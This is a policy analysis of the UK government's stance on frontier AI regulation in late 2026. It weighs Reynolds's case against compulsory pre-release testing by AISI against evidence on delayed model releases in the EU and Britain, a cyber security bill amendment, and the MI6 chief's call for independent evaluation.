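In September, October and November, ministers listed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill among their responses to the risks of AI. The bill mainly concerns the organisations that hackers attack. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules.

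Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. But ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.

An AI company could comply with all of this without showing AISI a model. An earlier amendment, which the government tabled on 19 October, might change that. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith reads the amendment as much stronger, saying ministers could require developers to test their models and could impose sanctions on those that did not comply.

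The power would reach developers through their customers. Smith writes that if an energy company used a frontier model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The two descriptions are compatible, since ministers can take a broad power for a modest purpose and later use it for others. Smith complained that Parliament would have about one day to examine the clause.

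Even on the broad reading, the amendment would not create a testing system by itself. The government planned to follow it with secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and to consult the industry. A consultation would not require anyone to do anything, and a promised one may not open, as Peter Kyle's experience in 2024 showed.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | What they would have to do |
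|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign it | Unknown, since only the four guardrails exist so far |
| AI Cabinet committee and £500 million | Nobody outside government | Nothing |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | Meet tougher security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours |
| October's AI amendment to the bill | Possibly AI developers, as critical suppliers | Nothing until ministers make detailed rules; after that, perhaps accept inspections and carry out tests |
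| Compulsory testing, which Reynolds rejected | Frontier developers | Let outsiders test each model before release |

### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds's case against a law runs in four steps:

1. Companies build frontier models abroad.
2. One country's law cannot govern them.
3. A law could cost Britain access to the models.
4. Losing access would leave Britain less safe.

He said developers build the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a lag, in China, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). This is nearly right, though Google DeepMind is a partial exception.

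Whether one country can govern these models depends on what the law is for. Reynolds seems to have had two different proposals in mind. *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that his warning was about a legal move to slow AI development. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. On the same programme, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, had called for a pause in AI training. Reynolds's argument is very strong against a pause imposed by Britain alone, which would stop almost nothing because hardly anybody trains frontier models there.

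Reynolds also rejected a testing duty, and the argument is much weaker here. Reynolds said that rules with no one to regulate are as bad as having all the players and no rules, but a testing duty could apply when a company offers a model to British customers, so there would be companies to regulate. The government would learn what the model can do before hospitals and banks have to deal with the consequences, even if training in California continued at full speed.

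Parliament already regulates foreign technology companies this way, for example by letting Ofcom fine online platforms. If Smith's account of the October amendment is right, the government asked Parliament for powers over AI developers anywhere in the world seven weeks before Reynolds said no single country could pass such a law.

His claim that Britain could end up without the technology it needs to deal with the risks, reported by Business Quarter, has better support. The government's own pilots, which found 1,352 weaknesses, depended on frontier AI. Smith gives another case from October, when someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. Britain would be worse off if its defenders had to use last year's models while foreign attackers used this year's, and no British law could stop those attackers from using the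 newest models.

The harm would depend on how long the UK went without access to a new model. A three-week wait would do some harm, occasionally serious, while permanent exclusion would be a disaster for British cyber defence. Reynolds spoke of lost access but did not say whether he expected a delay or permanent exclusion.

### Whether regulation has kept models out

The best evidence on this comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases (about 41) in the EU and 7% (about 26) in Britain.

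The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of them. Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because companies do sometimes keep models out of places whose rules they dislike. Meta did this most, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, urged policymakers to consider delays when designing AI rules.

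The details give Reynolds less support. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its effect on training with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or video had more trouble than those that handled text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. Smith uses the 7% figure as a warning against the October amendment, but it mostly reflects a privacy law that Britain has had for years.

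The delays also seldom affected the most capable models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build applications with the model from the start. Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties for developers were already binding, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain.

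This evidence has two large gaps. The data ended before the Commission could fine developers, so companies may have treated the Act as less of a threat than it later became. A month after the fines became possible, OpenAI was still giving its newest model to an EU agency for testing, which is mildly reassuring but only one case. The study also provides no direct evidence on compulsory state testing, because neither the EU nor Britain required it. Publishing a summary of training data is less burdensome for developers than having to wait for a government laboratory to test a model.

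Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but Britain had fewer delays. The researchers think this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, a British testing law that specified from the start what AISI needed and how long it could take would carry less risk than one that left these points unclear.

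### Would Britain be worth the trouble?

Britain has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million. A company might accept rules in a market as large as the EU that it would not accept in Britain, so the EU's experience doesn't necessarily show how companies would respond to British rules.

Still, the comparison a company would make is between the cost of complying and the value of its British sales. Suppose Britain brings in 4% of a developer's annual revenue, an invented but plausible figure, and a testing law delays each British launch by three weeks. Even if all British sales stopped during those weeks, one delay would cost

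4% × 3/52 ≈ 0.23% of annual revenue

Leaving the UK would cost the company the full 4% of its revenue, about 17 times as much as delaying one launch. The delay would probably cost less than estimated, because customers would keep paying for the older model. Even with four launches a year, the company would lose less than 1% of its revenue, so it would still do better by staying. The tests themselves would add little cost for a developer that already gives AISI its models.

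The calculation changes if the law also lets a regulator block a launch for months or demand a costly redesign for Britain alone. A company might also leave at a loss to discourage larger countries from copying the law. These are good reasons to write a narrow law with a time limit for testers, but they do not show that every testing duty would drive developers away. Reynolds does not appear to have offered evidence that it would.

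Companies could most easily meet demands that match what they already do elsewhere. Most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which involves independent evaluation for many new models. If Britain accepted the same paperwork and added a short period of access for AISI, the extra burden would be fairly small.

### Two kinds of access

Reynolds used "access" mainly to mean that British people and businesses can use a model. According to Constantin, The Guardian also reported that officials feared a new regulator might lead to AISI losing its early access to American tools, which lets it test models before anyone else gets them.

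Britain can have one kind of access to frontier models, for use or for early testing, without having the other. In June 2026 it lost the use of two models that AISI had already tested, when Washington barred foreign nationals from them. In September it lost early access for testing, when Fable 5.1 went on general release and AISI had not seen its twin, Mythos 5.1, beforehand.

A company might respond to a testing duty by launching later in Britain, which would inconvenience customers but still give AISI time to test the model. Officials instead fear that a law might lead companies to withdraw the extra help they now volunteer. That would be a real loss, and its size is hard to estimate in advance.

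Losing the companies' help would matter more if that help were dependable. AISI's early access has lately been very valuable. Constantin mentions a finding that two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. But the White House could interrupt that access in September just by asking companies to hold back.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The events of 2026 support this. The EU had a frontier AI law that year and Britain did not, yet the US government treated them much the same. Reynolds was right that Britain could lose access to frontier models, but declining to legislate had not protected it.

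A stronger version of his argument would be that a British law might anger the US government, which could then tell companies to withhold their models from Britain for longer. Labour sources had given a similar reason for the delay of the original bill. This is possible, and ministers might not have wanted to jeopardise the recent October agreement to let AISI resume its work. If this was the real worry, though, the decision depended on how ministers thought Donald Trump would react and had little to do with the size of the British market.

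### The replies from Byrne and MI6

Constantin reported that Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right as a matter of law. Britain decides which cars and medicines may go on sale there, even though it does not make most of the ones its people use.

Byrne's answer works best for products such as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic wants to sell to ordinary customers. It doesn't cover a model that the developer offers only to American organisations, or one that a Chinese laboratory gives away online. It also does little about the danger Burnham had described a week earlier, of a company using a powerful model internally to build the next one. Parliament's power over sales therefore covers only part of what the government says it is worried about.

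The same weekend, on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. At the Doha Forum, an international policy conference, she said this evaluation should become an established requirement of AI development, and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Her proposal covered open-weight models, Business Quarter reported.

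Metreweli wanted testing before release to become normal, but neither Business Quarter nor Constantin reports her calling for a British Act to achieve this. An international standard or pressure from large customers might also make it normal. She and Reynolds, who spoke the next day, were therefore addressing slightly different questions, though newspapers could easily present their remarks as a clash.

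The comparison made by the head of MI6 still gives some support to a law. Aircraft makers and drug companies submit to safety assessment because they cannot sell their products without it. In February Narayan had rejected the comparison with medicines and said that AI was more like the internet.

Metreweli also compared worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, with AISI's annual funding of £80 million. This ratio of more than 25,000 to one exaggerates the problem, because much of the £2 trillion goes on chips and buildings that AISI does not need to match. But it is a fair warning about Burnham's plan to offer AISI's services to other countries as well as to the companies, because AISI already struggles to finish its tests before a launch and the plan would increase demand for them.

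Reynolds said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight instead of a new law, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This doesn't answer Metreweli or Byrne, since no sector regulator is responsible for a model before its release.

### What was left of the August signal

Reynolds narrowed the August signal considerably without withdrawing it. Narayan had made regulation depend on how well voluntary testing was working. Reynolds objected that Britain could lose access if it passed a law, a risk that exists however badly voluntary testing performs. If the government holds both positions, a failure of voluntary testing is no longer enough to make it consider compulsory tests, because ministers would also have to believe that the companies would stay.

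The release of Mythos 5.1 was a reason to consider a law under Narayan's August condition. Someone following Reynolds could instead see it as a reason for caution, because it showed how easily Britain could lose access.

His interview did not rule out other kinds of regulation. Ministers could still require reports of near misses, use whatever powers the October amendment gave them, or bring in the domestic protections that Burnham had kept in reserve. If Smith's reading of the amendment is correct, the government could have the power to order tests even though it publicly opposed making them compulsory.

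Reynolds's television interview is not necessarily the government's final position, just as Narayan's interview with Reuters was not settled policy. Reynolds is more senior than Narayan, and his department oversees frontier technology, so his view should carry more weight for now. But Burnham chairs the new committee, and he had committed himself less firmly than Reynolds did.

Reynolds's objection would be much weaker if other large markets required the same tests, because a developer could not avoid them by leaving Britain. The Manchester Compact might achieve this. His reasoning also implies that a British testing law has to wait for an agreement that the US government is willing to sign.
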